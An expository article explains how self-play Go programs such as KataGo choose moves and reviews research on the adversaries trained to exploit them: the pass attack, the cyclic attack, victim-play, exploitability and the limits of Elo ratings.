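# Exploitable blind spots in self-play game programs: whether they recur from game to game, and whether more computing power removes them

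## How does a self-play Go program choose its moves?

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. Since 2017 the strongest Go programs have learned the game by self-play. They begin with random moves, play millions of games against copies of themselves, and adjust a neural network to the results. David Wu introduced one of these programs, KataGo, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo plays far above human level, although weak opponents that specialise in exploiting its errors can beat it. To choose a move, KataGo first evaluates the position with its neural network, then checks that evaluation by searching through possible continuations.

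### The rules of the game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board.

An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with only one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill every liberty outside it and then play in the eye to take the last one. Two separate eyes prevent this, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone in either would have no liberty of its own and capture nothing. Go players call a group with two eyes alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still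 on the board. Often two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes. They then race to capture each other, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

The rules ban any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, because otherwise two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. In this situation, called a ko, the player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

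A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets one point for each of its stones on the board and one for each empty point they surround. White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs usually play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which omit this step. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that KataGo uses, in which the computer removes enemy stones inside provably safe areas and then scores the board as it stands. A player who passes too early can therefore lose points that a human opponent would have conceded.

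When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, commonly between two and nine. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine extra stones has a virtually 100% chance of winning against any opponent, human or machine.

### The network and its two outputs

Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, far too many for any program to calculate a game to its end from the opening. A neural network supplies an estimate instead. It is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero, write it as

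$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where *s* is the position and *θ* stands for the weights. The output **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and the part of the network that produces it is the policy network. The output *v* estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and comes from the value network. The two share most of their layers, so they are really two ends of one network. KataGo's value output takes the form of a probability of winning.

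According to Wu, the input to KataGo's network has 18 yes-or-no features for each point of the board, including the last five moves and whether a stone's group has one, two or three liberties. If a group has four or more, the network has to compute the number from the pattern of stones. Ten more numbers describe the game as a whole, including the komi and the variant of the rules.

Most layers of the network are convolutional, meaning they compute a new value for each point from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from one corner therefore needs many layers to reach the opposite one. Wu added global pooling, which takes averages and maxima over the entire board at a few places in the network and feeds them back to every point. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he gives ko as a reason, since the right local move can depend on which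 threats exist in a distant corner.

### One visit of tree search

The program chooses its moves by tree search, which works better than playing the move with the highest policy probability. It builds a tree with the current position as its root and possible continuations as its branches, and enlarges the tree in steps called visits.

A visit starts with selection. From the root the program walks down the tree, and at each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest score

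$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q(s,a)* is the average value, for the player to move at *s*, of all positions the search has evaluated after move *a*. *P(s,a)* is the probability the policy network gives the move. *N(s)* is the number of earlier visits that continued from *s* to any move, and *N(s,a)* is the number that chose *a*. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second term; Wu used 1.1. The first term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well. The second steers it towards moves that have a high policy-network probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate.

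Some made-up numbers show the effect, with *Q* as a winning chance between 0 and 1. After 100 visits, the favourite move has a policy probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63. A second move has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61. The search visits the favourite next, but after about twenty more visits it tries the second move again. A third move has a policy probability of 0.001 and no visits. It has no average yet, so KataGo gives it a provisional one, say 0.45, which is somewhat below the value of the current position. If the other averages stay the same, the search will make close to ten thousand visits before it first tries this move. A search can correct the policy network, but for a long time it examines only the moves to which the network gives a higher probability.

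The same rule picks the opponent's moves in the search tree, with the values reversed. The search therefore models an opponent that favours the same moves as the program and evaluates positions the same way.

In the expansion step, when the walk reaches a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree, the program adds that position. It then evaluates the position by running the network once, which gives a value for the position and policy probabilities for the next moves. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the true result instead. Finally, it backs up along the path to the root, updating the average *Q* of each move with the new value and raising each move's visit count by one. When the program has used all its visits, it normally plays the root move with the most visits.

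Traditional chess programs such as Stockfish instead assume that each side plays its best move at every level, so the value of a whole line can depend on a single position at its end. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network's errors would then pass directly to the root, whereas averaging over many positions lets them cancel. AlphaZero also searched far fewer positions in chess, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. However, averaging cancels errors only if some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the value network makes the same mistake about every position in a branch, averaging doesn't reduce it.

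### How self-play trains the network

At the start of training the weights are random and the program's moves are close to nonsense. It plays games against itself and uses tree search for both sides. For each position that it keeps as a lesson, it stores *π*, the share of visits that each move received, and later *z*, the result of the game for the player to move, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then shifts the weights by small steps so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. In AlphaZero's form it is

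$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the value network's estimate *v* was far from the result. The second is large when the policy network gave low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third, scaled by a small constant *λ*, penalizes large weights. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

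The network improves by learning to imitate the search. As Wu explains to Go Magic, the network and search together play better than the network alone, so imitating their play makes the network stronger. A new search that uses the improved network is then stronger again.

The value network gets less information from training than the policy network does, because a complete game of Go gives it only one win or loss to learn from, while each position gives the policy network a whole distribution of visits to imitate. KataGo's training compensates in two ways. First, it runs a full search of 600 and later 1,000 visits on only a quarter of the turns, and a quick search of 100 or 200 on the rest, so the same computing power produces more finished games. Second, the network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Wu argues that when one misjudged region decides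 a game, the loss alone doesn't identify the cause, but the ownership of the points shows where the error was. In his shorter test runs, training without these extra targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

During self-play, the program also mixes random noise into the policy probabilities at the root of the search tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that it tries moves it would otherwise ignore. Even so, the network learns only from positions that come up in its own games. Wu showed how much this matters in an informal experiment described on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project. He chose a famously hard problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. The problem involves strange shapes and enormous capturing races, and the June 2019 version of KataGo, like other programs of its time, failed on it almost completely. Wu then trained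 the network for one more week on 28 graphics processors (GPUs), starting about 70% of the self-play games from positions in the problem and providing no human evaluations of those positions. The new network found most of the surprising moves that human analysts had discovered over the years and responded correctly to a difference of a single liberty in the main fights, although it still misjudged some side lines.

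### Computing power in training and in play

That week of extra training changed the network's weights. More computing power during a match allows more search visits but leaves the weights unchanged, and nothing from the search tree is kept after the game. Much of the computing power used in training also goes to tree search, because self-play needs it, but training uses the results of those searches to update the weights.

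A downloaded copy of KataGo normally plays with a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. It learns nothing from a game, whether it searches for a second or an hour on each move. The network improves only through further training, which produces new weights. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, therefore treat training and search as separate variables. They gave endgame puzzles with known perfect solutions to a strong and a weak network, testing each without search and with different amounts of it.

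The amount of computing needed for training differs widely between programs of the same family. AlphaZero came first. It learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go with the same architecture, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with showing that one program design can be both general and strong. Facebook's researchers then built a replica for Go, ELF OpenGo, which took about 74 GPU-years to train, spread over 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Volunteers trained another replica, Leela Zero, over several years. Wu reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 V100 GPUs, which is about 1.4 GPU-years, or one fiftieth of the computing. With both programs using 1,600 visits per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo.

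In June 2020, the KataGo project completed a training run of about five months that made the program significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best networks. Volunteers have continued the training on their own machines. That work is still going on; on 15 September 2026, the KataGo training site announced the end of support for versions older than 1.18.0. Wang and colleagues attacked a network from 2022 and estimated that its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 running for one day. The 19-day run of 2019 took 513 GPU-days.

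### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of that 2022 network with and without search. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. Without search, the policy network alone rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. This agrees fairly well with results on an online Go server, where a slightly older network without search ranked close to the hundred best players in Europe. With 8 visits per move, the estimate rises to about 3,060, which would put KataGo among the top 500 players in the world. They consider it superhuman from about 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time.

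Search can outweigh a great deal of training. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against a network of roughly the 2019 strength that used 1,600 visits per move, even though the 2022 network had about thirty times as much training. The benefit of search grows with the logarithm of the visits, so each doubling adds a similar number of points but requires twice as many extra visits as the doubling before it.

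The ratings on the human scale are less certain than the results between programs. Wang and colleagues anchored them to ELF OpenGo's 20 games against four leading professionals, all of which it won, and estimated KataGo's ratings through a chain of matches between programs. This method works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a stronger opponent will reliably beat a weaker one too. That is a reasonable assumption among players who all try to play good Go.

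## When is an error an exploitable blind spot and not ordinary weakness?

An error is an exploitable blind spot when the program makes it in a whole class of positions, an opponent can bring such positions about on purpose, the error decides the game, and a much weaker player would avoid it. A lost game doesn't by itself reveal such a defect, because no program plays Go perfectly. For example, when KataGo loses to a copy of itself that has more visits, it loses because the copy plays better Go.

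In the main example, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary wins by the cyclic attack: it lures KataGo into connecting its stones in a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's value network usually gives it more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture. Yet according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), an amateur could defend virtually every time by first capturing the group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot escape.

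Other known failures meet only some of the conditions. Go programs used to make mistakes in a complicated corner opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, and a player can beat a program by finding a game it once lost and replaying the key moves. Both failures depend on one particular sequence of moves. A co-author of the cyclic attack draws this distinction in the comments on a blog post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, saying that the attack wins consistently without repeating specific moves.

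Lan and colleagues (2022) found that adding two carefully chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could produce those positions, because KataGo would have had to choose a poor move on the previous turn. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could make it resign. KataGo's early failure on the Japanese problem of 1713 isn't a blind spot either, since that problem is famously hard for people too.

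### Exploitability

Game theory has a general measure of how badly a strategy can fail. Let *π* be the victim's strategy and *σ* any strategy for its opponent, and let *u(σ, π)* be the opponent's average result, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The exploitability of *π* is

$$e(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v^*$$

where *v\** is the value of the game, the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The strategy that achieves the maximum is called the best response.

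Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses to the same opponent by 0.25 a round on average. A player who chooses each with a probability of one third has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can beat that player on average.

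Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws, and if the players choose colours at random, the value of the game is 0. Exploitability then equals 2*w* − 1, where *w* is the share of games that the best possible opponent wins. This share may be close to 1 for every existing program, because a perfect opponent wins whenever the program has the colour that loses under perfect play, and otherwise needs the program to make only one decisive mistake. High exploitability is therefore not sufficient for a blind spot. It matters how weak a player can be and still exploit the program.

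Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain that finding a best response requires going through the whole game tree, which has been done for some small games, but Go has far too many positions. They instead train an opponent to approximate the best response. In small games their estimate converged to the true exploitability. In Go, their opponent won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

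Any trained adversary gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95.

A failed attack does not put an upper bound on how exploitable a program is. The same team's first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. After the team blocked this with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all of its 1,000 test games. But the team then trained a new adversary, the cyclic one, which won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search.

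### A loop that ratings cannot represent

The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into a probability of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Solving for the difference gives

$$R_A-R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.973, the adversary's lead over KataGo is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.973/0.027), or about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating is 4,500 at 512 visits and must be higher at 4,096, so the adversary's rating would be above 5,100. The best human, rated 3,845, should then win fewer than one game in a thousand against it.

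Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a beginner at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu. Lower kyu numbers mean stronger players, and GNU Go, a free program that is very weak by current standards, ranks between 10 and 11 kyu there.

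These games were not quite a fair test, because the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies even when it played a person. Wang and colleagues didn't test the adversary with a correct model of its human opponents, but they expect it would have made little difference, because the adversary already does much worse against some other versions of KataGo.

The novice had never played Go before the project began, and he lost to KataGo even when he tried to copy the adversary's strategy, according to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a newsletter article on an early stage of the project. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. These results are non-transitive, and no set of ratings can describe them. If *a*, *k* and *n* are the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and the novice, then *a* − *k*, *k* − *n* and *n* − *a* would all have to be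 positive, which is impossible because they add up to zero.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that Elo finds ratings for any players once they have played enough games. Suppose three players form a cycle in which each wins 97.3% of its games against the next, and every pair plays equally often. All three would get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even contest in every pairing and be badly wrong each time.

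With less balanced schedules, a player's rating depends on who is in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of a player can distort everyone's Elo ratings. The adversary would rank first in a pool made up mostly of copies of KataGo, but it ranked as a novice among the public on KGS.

Even without such loops, a single number per player may not be enough to describe their relative strength. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives examples with three players in which the stronger player always has the advantage over the weaker one, yet Elo ranks them wrongly. The formula assumes that rating differences add up along a chain of players, but real results don't always fit that assumption. Wang and colleagues had a related problem estimating the strength of the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues had attacked. They got 3,174 from one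 chain of comparisons and 3,813 from another, although neither included an adversary. The exact figures were unreliable because the reference programs were so much weaker than the replica.

Ratings also measure only relative strength. For the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) could set the zero of its scale at perfect play, because a program exists that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Full-size Go has no such reference point, so a rating of 4,500 doesn't show how far KataGo is from perfect play.

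Some researchers had expected loops to be rare at KataGo's level. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a picture of real games as spinning tops, with many loops among players of medium skill, fewer among beginners and fewest among the strongest. Wang and colleagues took this to imply that results involving KataGo should be mostly transitive, and the adversary is a clear counterexample. The picture may still be right about programs that all try to play well, since a pool of such programs would never include anything like the adversary. Elo ratings are useful for comparing programs in that pool, but they don't limit how badly a highly rated one can do against an opponent from outside it.

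Wang and colleagues use non-transitivity to test whether they have found an attack. An adversary that beat KataGo and every other opponent would be a stronger Go program. That might be an important result, but it would expose only ordinary weakness.

### Three measures of robustness

Because exploitability is impractical to measure, Tseng and colleagues propose three measures that researchers can at least partly test. Human robustness comes closest to the definition of a blind spot. It involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can, at any point, ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no point at which this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than the program alone.

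The observer is included because the person would otherwise have to predict where the program will fail. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it could also spoil an attack that relies on those stones. The players would lose that protection once they learned to leave dead stones alone.

None of the defended programs that Tseng and colleagues tested was human-robust. One suitable opponent is enough to show that a program is not human-robust, but proving that it is would require checking every opponent in the set. The set also needs some limit. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that is far stronger than the program but resigns as soon as it detects human help. No practical program could pass against that opponent, however well it played.

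Training-compute robustness is the cost of producing a successful adversary. For a program *π* with a fixed amount of computing per move, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T} C(T)$$

where *C(T)* is the computing used by a training method *T*, and the minimum covers all methods whose adversary beats *π* in at least a share 1 − *p* of games without using more computing per move than *π* does. If *p* is 0.1, the adversary has to win 90% of the time. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's robustness at *p* = 0.027 is at most 2,223 GPU-days. That is 14% of the minimum that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo's own training, and about 10% of a later and higher estimate by Tseng and colleagues.

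The true figure could be much lower, because nobody can try every training method, and a more efficient attack would reduce it even if KataGo stayed the same. It also depends on the attacker's access. In these experiments the attacker could run the victim's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. An attacker with the weights could copy the program and win half the games with no training at all.

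Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more computing power per move. A robust program should correct its mistakes when it has time to check them. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. If the program improves much more slowly against the adversary, extra search isn't correcting the error at the normal rate.

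How much search helps depends heavily on the adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that their defended programs improved fairly quickly with search against some adversaries. But those adversaries had taken little compute to train, and they won because the programs made mistakes that an amateur would avoid. A good result on this measure therefore doesn't establish robustness on the other two. A full assessment would have to use the adversary against which search helps least.

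### May such a program be called superhuman?

Wang and colleagues described KataGo with search as "near-superhuman" in an earlier workshop version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The final paper, written after they had developed the attack further, calls it superhuman, meaning that its estimated rating is above that of any human.

The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects that description. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the attack, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. The post argues that the match score is what counts, wherever the winning idea came from. By the same reasoning, a chess player who used a computer to find a refutation of Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening, and won with it, would still have beaten Carlsen.

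One reader replied that people can only *execute* this strategy, which a KataGo-style training run had found using 7 to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The reader thought that if someone could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it, it would be unclear who had really beaten him. Another pointed out that Carlsen would probably have an answer to the refutation. A frozen network can't prepare an answer, so it will keep making the same mistake for as long as opponents provoke it.

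One argument for judging KataGo by its average play is that people normally compare players by their usual results, and by that standard it is far stronger than any human. Go players, including professionals, had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did. KataGo's average strength is what matters to a professional who wants to know whether an ordinary opening move was good.

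Judging a program by its worst case makes more sense when an opponent has a reason to look for errors. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the attack project, says his team now prefers "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Both descriptions are more accurate than "superhuman" alone.

The match-score argument, however, leads to false conclusions. If beating KataGo were enough to show superior strength, the adversary would be the strongest Go player in the world, and the novice who beats the adversary would be stronger still. Human robustness is a better basis for the objection because it lets us compare the decisions a program and a person would make in the same position. When a ring of its stones is about to be captured, KataGo often plays a worse move than an amateur would.

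## How are blind spots found?

The main method is to train a second program to beat a frozen copy of the first. This takes a lot of computing power, but a successful adversary proves that an opponent can make the program err in a real game. Researchers also test programs on single positions for which another source provides a better evaluation. These tests take much less computing power and can prove that a program misjudges a position, but not that any opponent could reach it.

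### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary with KataGo's own training method, but replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. The adversary plays all its training games against a frozen victim, KataGo, and learns only from the positions where it is to move. If it also learned from the victim's turns, its policy network would learn to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.

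The attacker needs query access to the victim's network but not its weights, and anyone who downloads KataGo has both. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary starts with random weights. An attacker who can't read KataGo's weights couldn't start from them, and Wang's team also wanted the adversary to explore odd moves, whereas training a strong network further might only produce a stronger Go player. But a random player loses virtually every game against KataGo, so the results give little information about which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the owner of each point, help because they differ between lost games.

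The team also trained the adversary on a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. The KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history, so the adversary can start against an early, weak network and move to a later one once it wins more than half its games. The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. The first 11 used successive KataGo networks without search, starting with a very small one. The other 17 used the newest network and raised its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

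The resulting adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. The adversary normally uses 600 search visits per move.

### Predicting the victim's replies

Ordinary tree search uses one network for both sides. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent uses the same network, but it would be a mistake in victim-play. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that works only if KataGo ignores a threat. The adversary's network has learned to recognize the threat, so a search that used this network for both sides would predict that KataGo will defend, and would reject the trap.

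Wang and colleagues therefore let the victim's network choose the victim's moves inside the adversary's search tree. When the victim is to move in position *s*, the search draws the next move *a* at random, using the probabilities from the victim's policy network:

$$a \sim p_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

On the adversary's turns, the search uses the usual selection rule with the adversary's own policy network. The averages *Q* and counts *N* in that rule include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, presumably because the adversary's network has never trained on the victim's turns.

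Suppose, with made-up numbers, that KataGo's policy network gives the defence against a trap a probability of 10% and moves elsewhere 90%. The adversary wins if KataGo ignores the threat and loses if it answers. After many visits, the adversary's search estimates the trap's chance of winning at close to 0.9, so the adversary sets it. A search that assumed KataGo would defend would put that chance near zero.

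The team calls this the sample variant, or A-MCTS-S. It models a victim without search almost exactly but underestimates one that searches. KataGo averages its policy over rotated and mirrored copies of the board before it chooses a move. A second variant, S++, copies this step, which can make each prediction take up to eight times as much computation. The recursive variant, R, runs a complete new search for every victim move in the tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million visits for a single move. Even R doesn't predict every reply, since KataGo's search is partly random.

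The variant that needs the least computation, S, was good enough. The team trained both of its main adversaries with S, and S++ did no better in matches against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The recursive variant, R, helped an earlier version of the cyclic adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits and won all of its test games with R. The final version already did so well with S that R gave no improvement at up to 128 victim visits, and at much higher counts a full simulation took too much computation to test.

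Simulating only part of the victim's search can still correct some of the adversary's own mistakes. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, the adversary lost nine. Kellin Pelrine found that in five of these losses it had trapped the ring and then let it escape. When the team replayed those five decisions with the recursive variant, the adversary found the winning move each time, needing between 10 and 100,000 simulated victim visits. So KataGo's wins don't always show that it defended well. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own had no such benefit and may have weakened it.

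### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the minimum estimate for training KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary plays mostly in one corner, which it keeps free of KataGo's stones, and leaves a few stones scattered across the rest of the board. KataGo surrounds far more territory, and a person would regard the scattered stones as dead. KataGo then passes, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The Tromp-Taylor rules leave the dead stones on the board, so the adversary gets its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty areas around the scattered stones.

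In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its average predicted winning margin was 134.5 points. But if it passed next, it would lose by an average of 86 points.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that KataGo would have won under the scoring people normally use. Others suspected that KataGo had learned, or been configured, to pass early, as a person might out of courtesy.

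Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every option for human-style play. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained on this version of the rules at least as often as on any other. Wu estimated that these rules made up between a few per cent and 20% of the training data, depending on which similar rule sets are counted. The reply shows that KataGo misjudged a result it had been trained to predict, but not that it misjudged the fighting on the board. KataGo could have kept its lead by playing on.

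The attack was also of little practical importance, because a small amount of search stops it. With the sample variant, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits per move. With the recursive variant, the win rate was 88% at 8 visits but fell to 8% at 16, and from 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

Some much cruder players could also beat KataGo without search. The team wrote one that places stones at random along the outermost free edge of the board, and as White it won 45% of its games. An older KataGo network lost every game to it and to a player that chose all its moves at random. These crude players usually won only because of White's komi, and none of them did well once KataGo searched with 4 visits. The trained adversary was not just using the same trick, since it won with either colour and often by more than 50 points.

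### A passing rule and its side effect

To block the attack, the team changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, and pass-alive territory is the area such groups securely enclose. The change also prevents KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it might fill its own eyes.

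The rule weakened KataGo by only about 30 Elo points. The modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The pass adversary lost every test game against the modified program.

But the rule also introduced a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. Both sides should leave the area alone, which at the end of the game means passing. In one example, KataGo with 128 visits was ahead by 8.5 points and needed only to pass. The modified version wasn't allowed to pass, so it played into the seki and lost by 25.5 points.

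The team learned of this from another adversary, which it had started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. This adversary repeatedly set up similar seki positions and beat the modified KataGo with them, but it lost to the original. Victim-play finds whatever wins against the particular program it trains on, including faults that a repair has just added, so it matters that the team also tested its next adversary against KataGo without the passing rule.

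### The cyclic attack

The team then produced the cyclic adversary by repeating the training, from random weights, against the modified KataGo. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the minimum estimate for KataGo's own training, but only about one million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. The share of computing is much larger than the share of games because the victim used up to 131,072 visits per move in the last games of the curriculum.

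The adversary was strong well before its training ended. After 750 GPU-days it won 65% of its games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The final version won 95.7%. Nearly half of the computing therefore raised this win rate by less than two percentage points, although the later training also prepared the adversary for victims with far more search.

The objection about scoring doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones, and agreeing on which stones are dead wouldn't return them to the board. The team checked that none of the adversary's wins came from an early pass. The adversary also beat the original KataGo, which rules out the passing rule as the cause. Wu independently confirmed both the pass attack and the cyclic attack, and others in the computer Go community reproduced the cyclic attack.

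The cyclic weakness appeared only after a rule had blocked the pass attack, which took much less computing power to find. Each run of victim-play tends to settle on one way of winning, so it can't show how many others exist.

### Estimating a best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a very similar method at about the same time, but to estimate exploitability. When one player's strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a single-player problem, whose best solution is by definition the best response. They look for it with a trained network and a tree search. As in the sample variant of Wang's team, the search uses the opponent's policy network to predict its replies. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the search also works out how likely each hidden hand is, given how the opponent has played.

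The team tested the method in cases where the right answer is known. Against opponents that moved at random, the trained player achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in most games. In several small games, the team also calculated strategies that were fairly good but still exploitable, and the method recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of their true exploitability. Nobody can make the same check in Go, but these results make it more plausible that the method finds a large part of the exploitability there too.

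For Go, the team attacked two versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. One had trained its value network on the final result of each game, the other on the program's own estimate 25 steps later. The second version was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them, but the trained opponent won about 40% of its games against it and only about 20% against the weaker version. Both figures are lower bounds on how often each version can be beaten, so a better attack might reverse the order. Still, a developer who chose between the two by their match results alone would have picked the one that lost more often to this attack.

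The attack succeeded much more often when the opponent trained on a curriculum, first against AlphaZero with 1 visit per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits, and 65% is the safer estimate for a program that searches.

This is strong evidence that AlphaZero was exploitable but weaker evidence of a blind spot. The article reports win rates in Go but doesn't describe a recurring mistake that a weak player would avoid. AlphaZero is also proprietary, so outsiders couldn't play against it to look for one. Other people could examine and learn the cyclic attack because they had access to KataGo and its published game records.

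The speed at which an opponent learns to exploit a program also gives some idea of how hard the program's weakness is to find. In Leduc, a simplified poker game, the team compared a player that always folds with a more sophisticated one. Their exact exploitabilities were almost the same, 1 and 1.01, but the opponent had more difficulty learning to exploit the sophisticated player.

### Tests on single positions

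Playing whole games takes a lot of computation, and it may be hard to isolate a program's mistake afterwards. Lan and colleagues instead start from a position in an existing game record and add one or two stones that shouldn't matter, usually deep inside territory that already belongs to one side. If the program's evaluation or choice of move then changes drastically, the program has made a mistake.

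Someone has to judge that the stones really don't matter. Lan and colleagues use an "examiner", KataGo's 40-block network with a search of 800 visits. Let *v* be the value from the program under test and *V* the examiner's value, both as winning chances between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the original position and *s′* the altered one. The basic attack on the value network succeeds if

$$|v(s)-V(s)| \le 0.15,\qquad |V(s)-V(s')| \le 0.1,\qquad |v(s')-V(s')| \ge 0.5.$$

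The program has to be roughly right about the original position and badly wrong about the altered one, and the examiner has to find the two positions about equally good. For attacks on the choice of move, a similar test requires the program to pick a good move before the change and a losing one after it.

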